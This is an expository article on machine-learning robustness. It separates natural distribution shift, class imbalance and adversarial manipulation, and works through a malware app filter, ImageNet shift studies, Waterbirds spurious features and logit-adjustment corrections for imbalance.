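# Natural distribution shift, class imbalance and adversarial manipulation as distinct threats to robustness

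## What it means for a model to be robust

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps performing acceptably in conditions that make errors more likely. In natural distribution shift, the world changes after training, without anyone trying to cause errors, so that the data the model receives in use no longer resemble its training data. In structural class imbalance, some classes are rare in both training and use. In adversarial manipulation, someone chooses inputs or training data to make the model err. These threats have different remedies, but people use the word "robust" for protection against any of them. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that the term is missing from the indexes of three influential machine learning textbooks.

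### What an ordinary test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of measured features, usually written x, and the class is the label, y. For a filter that screens apps for a phone store, x might record which permissions an app requests and which functions its code calls, while y is either "malicious" or "harmless". The rule that leads from x to y is learned rather than written by hand. A training algorithm searches for a rule that makes few mistakes on examples with known labels.

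Statisticians assume that examples come from a distribution, written P(x, y), which specifies how often each combination of features and label occurs. The training distribution supplies the examples a model learns from. The meaning of "test distribution" varies. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use it for the environment in which the classifier will work. Freiesleben and Grote call that environment the deployment distribution and use "test data" for examples that the developer sets aside. The two usages coincide only if the set-aside examples resemble the cases that arrive later, and most robustness problems start when they don't.

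To say how good a classifier f is, Moreno-Torres and colleagues count a loss L of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and average it over the whole distribution:

R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

This is the expected error, which with this loss equals the probability that f misclassifies a case drawn at random from p. Because the integral depends on p, the same classifier can have a different expected error under a different distribution. Expected error is therefore a property of a model and a distribution together, and a statement such as "this model is 98% accurate" is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

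Developers have to estimate R(f) because p is unknown. They split their labelled data at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a test set kept out of training. The average loss on the test set is a good estimate of the expected error if all cases, including future ones, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning relies on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm largely depends on whether it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark.

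Splitting a dataset at random makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either set more representative of the world. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks visible at the edges of the images. Held-out images from the same collection would show the same hooks, so the model would do well on them but fail at a hospital whose images lack the hooks.

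*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an "extremely brittle implicit contract" under which most systems are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rare in practice. Worse, a system may give no sign that this condition has failed. Some of the team had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that they failed on noisy ones but still output high confidence scores.

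### The app filter in numbers

Suppose a store tests its filter on 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious. The base rate, the share of cases that belong to the class of interest, is 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the filter catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 900 of 990, or 90.9%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the filter classifies correctly, here 900 plus 8,910 of 10,000, or 98.1%.

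The estimated expected error is the remaining 1.9%. If the 10,000 apps are a random sample from the distribution that matters, this estimate should be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true error (at 95% confidence). A larger test set would narrow that margin, but it would not make the assumption of random sampling any more likely to hold.

Expected error also treats the 100 missed apps and the 90 false alarms as equally bad, which a store would not. A missed app may empty someone's bank account, but a false alarm only takes some of a reviewer's time, unless false alarms lead reviewers to stop taking alarms seriously. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for hazard detectors with high recall and a low false-alarm rate to prevent this "alarm fatigue". Recall and the false-positive rate each describe the filter's behaviour within one true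 class, whereas precision mixes the classes and so also depends on the base rate.

Natural distribution shift would affect this filter if, for example, honest developers adopted a new advertising toolkit whose code resembles the malware in the training data. False alarms would then rise without anyone intending it. Structural class imbalance affects the filter from the start, because malicious apps are the smaller class and some malware families have too few examples to learn from. Adversarial manipulation would occur if a malware author reworked an app until the filter passed it, while keeping its harmful function.

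An auditor could easily confuse natural distribution shift with adversarial manipulation. If recall on the same mix of apps has fallen to 80% a year later, the filter now misses 200 malicious apps and its accuracy is 97.1%, whether the malware changed for reasons unrelated to the filter or malware writers learned to evade it.

### Robust to what?

In ordinary speech a coffee machine is robust, full stop. Freiesleben and Grote argue that for a model this way of talking leaves too much open, and they treat robustness as a relation. It holds between a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. Two further terms complete it: a domain, which is the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, which is how much movement in the target is acceptable. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than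 the tolerance. In symbols, for a target T, a modifier M, a domain D and a tolerance α:

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, and do(M) = m means that someone sets, or could set, the modifier to m. The claim is about what would happen under that change, so nobody has to carry it out.

For the app filter, the target might be recall, the modifier the deployment distribution, the domain the apps submitted in each of the next twelve months, and the tolerance five percentage points. "The filter is robust" then means that recall stays at 85% or above in every month, which can be checked. (Read literally, a distance would also count a rise to 96% as a failure, but a store would measure only falls.) Changing any of the four terms may change the verdict. For example, recall can hold steady while the false-positive rate doubles, and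 a filter that copes with next month's ordinary submissions may do badly on disguised apps. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, likewise requires a robustness study to specify what the model is robust against.

Freiesleben and Grote say that it generally makes little sense for a developer to avoid the question by making the domain as wide as possible, because every model has some deployment distribution on which its performance drops. In support, they cite the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results on the limits of learning algorithms.

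Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses a different argument to reach a related limit. The argument requires that whenever a classifier of handwritten digits labels a realistic image "2", it gives the same label to every realistic image within a fixed small distance. It also assumes that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through realistic images. An image labelled "2" can then be linked to any other realistic image by a chain of realistic images in which each step is shorter than the fixed distance. Each image in the chain must get the same label as the one before it, so the classifier must label either every realistic image "2" or none.

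Hornischer claims only "some intuitive plausibility" for the morphing assumption, and his main theorem relies instead on four general principles about robustness and trustworthiness. For apps, the simple version applies only if a chain of small edits, each leaving a permissible app, links harmless software to malicious software. Such a chain may exist, but even without one, requiring the same margin of safety around every input can rule out every useful classifier. Hornischer considers letting the margin vary from input to input, which he finds too weak, and a probabilistic notion of robustness, which he finds more promising.

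The words "for all" in the definition also mean that every condition in the domain counts equally, however unlikely. Suppose recall is 90% in eleven months and 70% in the twelfth. The average is above 88%, comfortably within the tolerance, but the filter is not robust on Freiesleben and Grote's account. They contrast this equal treatment with uncertainty quantification, which weights conditions by their probability. The strict reading suits adversarial manipulation well, because an attacker who can bring about the bad month will do so, however rare it was in the past. It can be too harsh for natural distribution shift, where a store might reasonably accept one poor month in a hundred.

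Stability alone is also of little use. A filter that passes every app has zero recall every year and under any attack. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under i.i.d. conditions as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

Structural class imbalance fits this account poorly because it can do damage without anything changing. Freiesleben and Grote open with four kinds of failure: misleading shortcuts like the X-ray hooks, natural distribution shift, attacks, and "performativity", in which a model's predictions alter people's behaviour. They don't list imbalance separately. Requiring good i.i.d. performance doesn't address it either if performance is averaged over all cases, because a rare class hardly affects the average. Imbalance matters instead for the choice of target. An evaluator who chooses overall accuracy can certify a filter as stable even if it misses most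 of a rare malware family every month, whereas recall on that family would show the problem at once.

### How research on the three grew apart

Part of the reason for the separation is practical. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a maker of self-driving cars has to worry about attacks, while an epidemiologist who models the spread of a virus can ignore them. They also mention in passing that machine-learning conferences reward work on narrow problems over general theory.

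Research on attacks began in computer security. *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in that field, starts its timeline in 1987, when Denning framed intrusion detection as a learning problem. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first studies of attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when two groups showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks into two kinds, attacks on the training data, now called poisoning, and attacks on inputs at the time of use, called evasion. Workshops on the subject began in 2007.

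Many later papers nevertheless date the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by fooling image-recognition networks with changes too small for people to see. Biggio and Roli object that this newer work developed independently and rediscovered phenomena that security researchers already knew. They belong to the older tradition and have a stake in this claim, but the dates of the papers and workshops support it.

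Distribution shift had its own literature, but the terminology was inconsistent. The first book to collect this work was Quiñonero-Candela's edited volume *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009). Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues still found half a dozen names in use for the basic idea, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and some researchers used the same name for different things. In their introduction, they list class imbalance, along with missing values and noise, as a separate line of work on data quality. They mention attackers as one of several circumstances in which a model is used in a different environment from the one it was trained in.

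AI safety researchers inherited these divisions. Amodei and colleagues describe five research problems related to accidents, including robustness to distributional shift. They define an accident as unintended harm arising from poor design, which all but excludes deliberate attacks. Their paper therefore gives attacks only one line near the end, under "Security", in a list of related problems that also includes privacy and fairness.

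In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, extended robustness to include attacks. Their agenda divides it into "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness", which concerns rare and extreme events, and "Adversarial Robustness". They judged that adversarial robustness was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences and that the other half was more neglected. Neither agenda gives class imbalance a heading. The closest either comes is the 2021 discussion of long tails, which gives the example of a stop sign in an unusual state, such as upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Hendrycks and colleagues did not consider their division final, and suggested that systems built to withstand an adversary's worst case might also cope better with bad luck.

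Researchers have continued trying to reunite these subjects. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, but still describes two research communities that need to collaborate more closely. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that fairness, robustness and generalisation are "different lenses on shared distributional challenges", so a remedy proven on one problem can transfer to another. In its benchmark comparisons, problems that the theory classes as equivalent differed by less than 3% in accuracy on the worst-served group. This result is encouraging, but it covers only problems the theory had already matched. It cannot by itself establish that a rare malware family and a malware author who rewrites an app after every rejection pose equivalent problems.

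## Natural distribution shift

No one chooses a natural distribution shift for its effect on a model, so the shift may hurt the model badly, slightly or not at all. For example, honest developers don't adopt a new advertising toolkit for its effect on an app store's filter. Defenders against attacks can start from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, but Raghunathan observes in *Beyond Adversaries* that many real-world shifts fit no convenient threat model. Researchers therefore often classify natural shifts by the part of the data distribution that changes.

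### Covariate, label and concept shift

The distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is given the input. P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is within a given class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the three main types of shift by which of these factors differs between training and use.

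Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the example of a survey in which some groups are harder to reach than others. If young people rarely answer the phone, a model trained on the survey has few of them to learn from, even if those who do answer are typical of their age.

Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Flu is more common in January than in July, but it causes the same symptoms in both months. A patient with those symptoms is therefore more likely to have flu in January. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu in July, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 30% have flu in January, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A model trained in July would diagnose too little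 flu in January.

Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. If a health authority lowers the blood-pressure reading that counts as high, some patients with unchanged readings get a different diagnosis. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept shift can occur wherever people define classes relative to a frame of reference.

Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. The advertising toolkit changes P(x), because apps containing that sort of code become more common. It may also change P(y | x) if a combination of features that used to indicate malware now usually indicates an advertisement.

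### Why models learn spurious features

A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely, typically calling a correlation spurious if it fails to hold at test time, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024). If nearly every photograph of a cow in a training set shows the cow on grass, a model can label most of the photographs correctly by detecting either the cow or the grass. Training lowers the model's average loss, and a correct answer lowers the loss whichever feature the model used. Relying on grass does no visible harm until the model has to label photographs of cows in other places, such as on a beach.

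Researchers study this problem with Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds onto scenes of land or water (*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, 2026). Its training set is 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land (*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, 2026). A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of these images, so learning to recognise the birds can add at most five percentage points. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, and the same rule is right only half the time. If 77% of the test images were still landbirds, answering "landbird" every time would do better. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) derives a similar mathematical case, in which a predictor does worse than one that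 ignores the input if the relation between a nuisance feature and the label changes enough.

Learning the birds properly would remove the last 5% of errors too, so it is less obvious why training doesn't go on to do that. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that even simple linear classifiers fail in this way on easy tasks, and traced the failure to geometric and statistical skews that a spurious correlation produces in the data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives a complementary account in which a trained network classifies the images that follow the correlation by a shared rule and fits the exceptions individually, so that a fixed disturbance of the input flips its answers on the exceptions far more often. The network can therefore get its training exceptions right and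 still fail on new ones. In Kumar's experiment, ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The Waterbirds shift is hard to place among the three types because whether P(y | x) has changed depends on which features count as x. If x is the whole image, this is a covariate shift, because the bird still determines the label and only how often each bird appears with each background has changed. For a model that uses only the background, it is a concept shift. In training, 85% of images with water (22 of every 26) show a waterbird. With balanced backgrounds and the same mix of birds, the figure falls to 23%.

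Shortcuts also occur outside artificial images of pasted birds. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data among those that researchers have found.

### Effective robustness and the ImageNet study of 2020

By 2020 researchers had developed many ways to make image classifiers withstand noise, blur, simulated fog and deliberate attacks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether these gains carried over to natural shifts. They called a shift natural if the images were unmodified and synthetic if someone had modified existing images to produce it. They tested 204 models in 213 conditions. All the models classified images into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,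 and 86 of them included some measure intended to increase robustness. One natural test set, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the procedure used to collect the original test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in a variety of scenes.

A simple comparison of accuracy on shifted images would have misled them, because a model that is better at everything will also be better on those. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the models without special robustness measures. For a given accuracy on the standard test set, β gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted one. The effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond that expectation:

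ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 70% on the shifted set, and those with 90% usually score 81%, then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −5, although B is more accurate on both sets.

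High effective robustness can still be useless if an intervention lowers both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore computed relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the intervention. On one test using neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of one common architecture averaged −8.5 points. Those models lost less accuracy under the shift, but were less accurate on the shifted data than they would have been without the training.

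On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly for ordinary models, and most methods meant to improve robustness did not raise shifted accuracy above that prediction. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to synthetic corruptions (r = 0.24) and not at all with robustness to attacks (r = −0.05). The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, which helped slightly and inconsistently. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, with about 300 times as much training data as the standard models, gained nothing. Some synthetic methods also helped. For example, combining two data-augmentation techniques, which alter training images to add variety, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

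Synthetic tests can help locate a model's likely failures, even if they are a poor basis for ranking models. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to predict which images a model would get wrong when the images were photographed from a screen or a printout. Across 44 classifiers, the fifth of the images that did worst under synthetic corruption included 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild print photographs. Choosing images by the model's ordinary confidence found 58% and 36%.

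### How models of 2025 and 2026 do

Many newer vision models learn from images paired with text from the web. They can classify "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing a picture with a short description of each class. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, and compares it with SigLIP 2, another model of this type. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model that learns from images alone, and tests it by adding a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. For comparison, *GRPO-TTA* (2026) lists results for a version of CLIP, an earlier image-text model. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

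| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7 | 60.9 | – | 47.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| Perception Encoder, ImageNet-trained classifier | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
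| DINOv3, ImageNet-trained classifier | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 |

ImageNet-A is a doubtful measure of natural shift, although its scores appear to show the most dramatic progress. Its photographs are unmodified, but its makers kept only those that an older model, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models more accurate than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on this set for every point gained on ImageNet. The high scores on ObjectNet should also be read with care, since they cover only the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet. On all 313 classes, the Perception Encoder's accuracy is 79.0%.

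The results on ImageNetV2 are less encouraging. Both models with ImageNet-trained classifiers lose 7 to 8 points, about as much as the best model of 2020, while the zero-shot models lose about 5. Adding the ImageNet-trained classifier to the Perception Encoder raises its accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet but only 1.4 on ImageNetV2, and lowers it on all four other sets. Different teams ran the two tests, so some of this may come from differences in procedure. Still, one would expect this pattern if models trained on ImageNet labels learn regularities specific to ImageNet.

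It is also unclear how much of a shift some of these tests still present. Sketches and paintings are new to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but hardly new to one trained on billions of web images. Part of the improvement may have come from adding the test conditions to the training data, which is a good remedy but doesn't show that the models cope better with conditions absent from their training. Results on less familiar material are weaker. The Perception Encoder identifies 41.1% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist, a test of species recognition, and 62.3% of the household items in Dollar Street. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, warns that vision-language models may degrade sharply on medical images, charts and documents. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models and found SigLIP 2 the most robust overall, while versions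 of CLIP tuned to resist attacks averaged only 34.17% on ImageNet-A.

Spurious features also mislead chatbots that accept images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations from errors that GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks, such as mistaking people walking with ski poles for skiers. They then generated new images containing each misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions, and guessing would have given 40.7%. The team kept only correlations that misled at least one of three other models, so the gap reflects hard cases rather than everyday use. All fifteen models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. *SpurLens* (2025) found similar gaps for multimodal models on Waterbirds, but cautions that some of the errors may occur because the pasted images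 look unnatural.

### The remedies and what each assumes

**Broader training data** helps if it covers the conditions in which the model will be used and includes enough cases that contradict the shortcut. Adding more data does not ensure this. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), training on a random selection of Waterbirds training images gave 52.3% accuracy on the worst group. Adjusting the shares of the four groups raised this to 63.7%, but using only difficult examples in those same shares gave 52.2%. The choice of examples therefore matters as well as the number from each group. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on images built around some of the spurious correlations they studied, and its accuracy on correlations left out of the fine-tuning rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that the shortcuts had often been useful.

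More data is no longer the only known way to improve robustness to natural distribution shift. With data and computing budget held fixed, Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by varying the cropping and lighting of training images more heavily. This works if the developer can roughly guess how future images will differ from the training images.

**Reweighting** addresses covariate shift without new labels. Write p(x) for the share of an input in training and q(x) for its share in use. If P(y | x) is the same in both, the expected error in use is

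Σ q(x) P(y | x) L = Σ p(x) P(y | x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L

where L is the loss on each case and the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Giving each training example the weight q(x) / p(x) thus makes the training data stand in for the data in use. If young people are 10% of a survey's respondents but 30% of the population, each counts three times and everyone else about 0.78 times. A model that errs on 20% of young people and 5% of others has an unweighted error of 6.5% and a weighted error of 9.5%, which is what the whole population would experience.

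The *Primer on Domain Adaptation* stresses that this method takes the target distribution of inputs as known. The method also needs every kind of input to occur in the training data, because no weight can make up for a group with no respondents. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead, and developers must first estimate the new class shares. For spurious features, developers can reweight groups such as waterbirds on land if they can identify them. Kumar identified them by checking which training images changed predicted label when slightly disturbed, and raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

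**Retraining** on recent labelled data relies on the fewest assumptions about the kind of shift and is the natural response to concept shift. But it depends on correct labels arriving soon enough and on the next few months resembling the last few. In the blood-pressure example, old records are easy to relabel because the rule is explicit, but an app store may learn that an app was malicious only after customers complain. Taori and colleagues add that data from the new conditions may be hard to record before a model goes into use.

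**Test-time adaptation** adjusts a model to the unlabelled data it meets in use. In *GRPO-TTA*'s comparison, a method called TPT, which tunes the text that describes the classes to CLIP, raised accuracy from 47.8% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A, but only from 46.1% to 47.9% on sketches. Without labels, such methods rely on signals such as the model's own confidence or its agreement across altered copies of an image. They work if those signals point towards the right answer more often than not. A model that is confidently wrong about a cow on a beach may become more confident in its mistake. Adaptation also gives an attacker who controls some of the incoming data a way to influence the model.

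**Monitoring** may alert the developer that a shift needs correcting, but it doesn't correct the shift itself. Without labels, it can detect only changes in the inputs or in the model's outputs, so it can't detect a pure concept shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data and found that they fail where categories and attributes have a strong spurious correlation. They did not fail in this way within single categories, where that correlation was absent.

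**Abstaining** means passing a case to a person when the model's confidence is below some threshold. It assumes that confidence is still informative under the shift and that someone can handle the cases. A method described in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) detected errors on ImageNetV2 better than competing methods but worked less well on ImageNet-A, whose images differ more from ImageNet. Wei and colleagues point out that a disturbed image may still get the right label but with so little confidence that the system rejects it, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure.

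### Why no method can correct every shift

All these remedies need either new labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same. Better algorithms cannot remove that need. Suppose a model meets a stream of unlabelled cases with two possible labels. In one possible world the old labelling rule still holds, and in another every label is reversed. The inputs are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only the inputs must give the same answers in both. Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, which means that

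error in world 1 + error in world 2 = 100%

If two worlds have the same inputs but opposite binary labels, a method with 2% error in one must have 98% error in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, its expected error is 50%, the same as random guessing. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* mentions such a reversal as a case where two tasks directly conflict. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states more generally that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

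Total reversal is rare, but the same ambiguity arises in ordinary data. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, "label the bird" and "label the background" would fit the data equally well. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that if spurious features separate the classes perfectly in every one of several training environments, no algorithm can tell those features from the ones that matter. The 5% of Waterbirds images that break the pattern make the problem solvable. Without them, someone would have to tell the developer that the label refers to the bird.

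## Structural class imbalance

A dataset is imbalanced if some classes occur in it much more often than others. The imbalance ratio is the share of the most common class divided by the share of the rarest:

ρ = max P(y) / min P(y)

If 1% of the submissions to an app store are malicious, the ratio of benign to malicious submissions is 99 to 1. Researchers call a dataset with many classes "long-tailed" if a few classes supply most of the examples and the many others supply very few. For example, in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on datasets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest.

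Class imbalance can cause errors even if the training data, the test data and next year's submissions all follow the same distribution. Retraining on recent data would not help, since recent data are just as skewed, and monitoring for distribution shift would detect none.

### Ratio, scarcity, subgroups and label shift

People use "imbalance" for several problems that need different remedies, including a skewed ratio and a shortage of rare examples. If 1% of apps are malware, a ratio of 99 to 1, a collection of a million apps contains 10,000 malicious ones, which is plenty to learn from, but a collection of 1,000 contains only ten. A set of ten malicious and ten harmless apps is balanced but still too small. A developer can compensate for a skewed ratio with a simple calculation, but can fix the shortage only by collecting more malware.

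A subgroup can also be rare within a well-represented class. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 malicious apps in the store's original test belong to one malware family, and the filter misses all 20. The filter's overall recall can still be 90%. Giving every malicious app more weight in training would still leave this family at 2% of the malware.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish class imbalance from "attribute imbalance", in which some property of the input other than its label is rare. One of their training sets had 167,093 chest X-rays, but only 506 in the smallest combination of label and attribute. They trained over 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods made models more reliable on rare groups under some types of imbalance or shift but not others.

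Class imbalance also differs from label shift, which is a change in class proportions, such as the rise in flu between July and January. Either can occur without the other. Many benchmarks combine the two by training models on skewed data and testing them on equal numbers from each class, and Yang and colleagues define class imbalance as this type of shift. A good score on such a benchmark means that a method can handle a move from skewed to equal classes, which is unlikely ever to happen in an app store.

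### Why the most accurate classifier can miss the rare class

Suppose that 99% of apps are harmless and 1% are malicious, and that a classifier has somehow learned the true probability of each label for every app. To make as few mistakes as possible, it has to choose the more probable label. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an app with features x is malicious are

P(malicious | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | malicious) / P(x | harmless)] × (0.01 / 0.99)

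These odds exceed 1 only if the first ratio on the right exceeds 99, so the most accurate classifier flags an app only if its features are more than 99 times as common among malicious apps as among harmless ones. If a combination of features is 50 times as common among malicious apps, then 50 out of every 149 apps that have it, or 34%, are malicious, but the classifier passes every app with that combination.

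If no combination of features makes an app more likely than not to be malicious, the most accurate rule is to pass every app. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this effect, using a simulated medical condition that affected 1% of patients. The paper used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an event, and classified patients as high-risk if their estimated probability was at least 50%. The median recall was 0%. The predictors were informative, since a model that used them perfectly would have given a patient with the condition a higher risk than one without it about 75% of the time. But they were rarely informative enough to raise a patient's probability from 1% to 50%.

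Neural network training produces the same tendency. With the usual loss, each training example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of the others, by an amount that depends on how much probability the network put on the wrong label. At the start of training, a two-class network gives both classes about 50%, so every example changes the scores by about the same amount. If 1% of apps are malware, then in a typical set of 100 apps, one raises the score for "malicious" and 99 lower it. Menon and colleagues, crediting Tan and colleagues, describe this as a strong inhibitory signal to rare labels. Networks also usually learn from small random batches. At the same 1% rate, just over half of all batches of 64 apps contain no malicious app, so the network learns from them only what harmless apps look like.

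### Correcting for class shares

An evaluator who cares equally about every class can use the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates within each class. With L classes,

BER(f) = (1/L) Σ P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

where the sum runs over the classes. A filter that passes every app has an ordinary error of 1% but a balanced error of 50%, because it gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

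Menon and colleagues show how to minimise this error. Because every class counts equally, the best label for an input is the one under which that input is most likely, which means the y with the largest P(x | y). Bayes' rule gives

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the same for every label, so the best label is the one with the largest P(y | x) / P(y). A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit and written f_y(x), and its estimate of P(y | x) is proportional to the exponential of that score. Taking logarithms, the rule is to choose the label with the largest

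f_y(x) − log π_y

where π_y is the share of class y in the training data. This is the prior correction. With shares of 99% and 1%, it adds 0.01 to the score for "harmless" and 4.61 to the score for "malicious". The difference is the logarithm of 99, so it exactly cancels the handicap in the odds. The filter now flags any app whose features are more common in malware than in harmless apps, which amounts to flagging it if its probability of being malicious exceeds 1%.

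Statisticians had long used this correction for two-class problems. Menon and colleagues applied it to neural networks with many classes, either by adjusting the scores of a finished network or by building the adjustment into the training loss. Doing both would correct twice. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, adjusting a finished network cut the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and changing the loss cut it to 22.3%. On iNaturalist, the species-recognition set, the two methods cut the error from 38.7% to 34.0% and 33.6% respectively, so most of the error remained on both datasets.

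Part of the reason may be that the derivation assumes accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't produce. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the log share by an adjustable factor, and the best value of that factor reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 19.1%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training share with the average probability that the network assigns to each class. In twelve comparisons on two long-tailed image sets, this improved existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

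The derivation also assumes that the examples within each class look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a shortage of examples undermines this assumption for rare classes, because a handful of training images may not cover the variety seen in use. Subtracting the log share then corrects for the class's frequency, but not for what the network has failed to learn about it.

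### The app filter at a lower base rate

The store's original test had 10% malware. Suppose a second store has only 1%, and that the filter has the same recall there, 90%, and the same false-positive rate, 1%. For 10,000 apps at each store, the results are:

| | 10% malware | 1% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps caught | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
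| Precision | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 98.9% |

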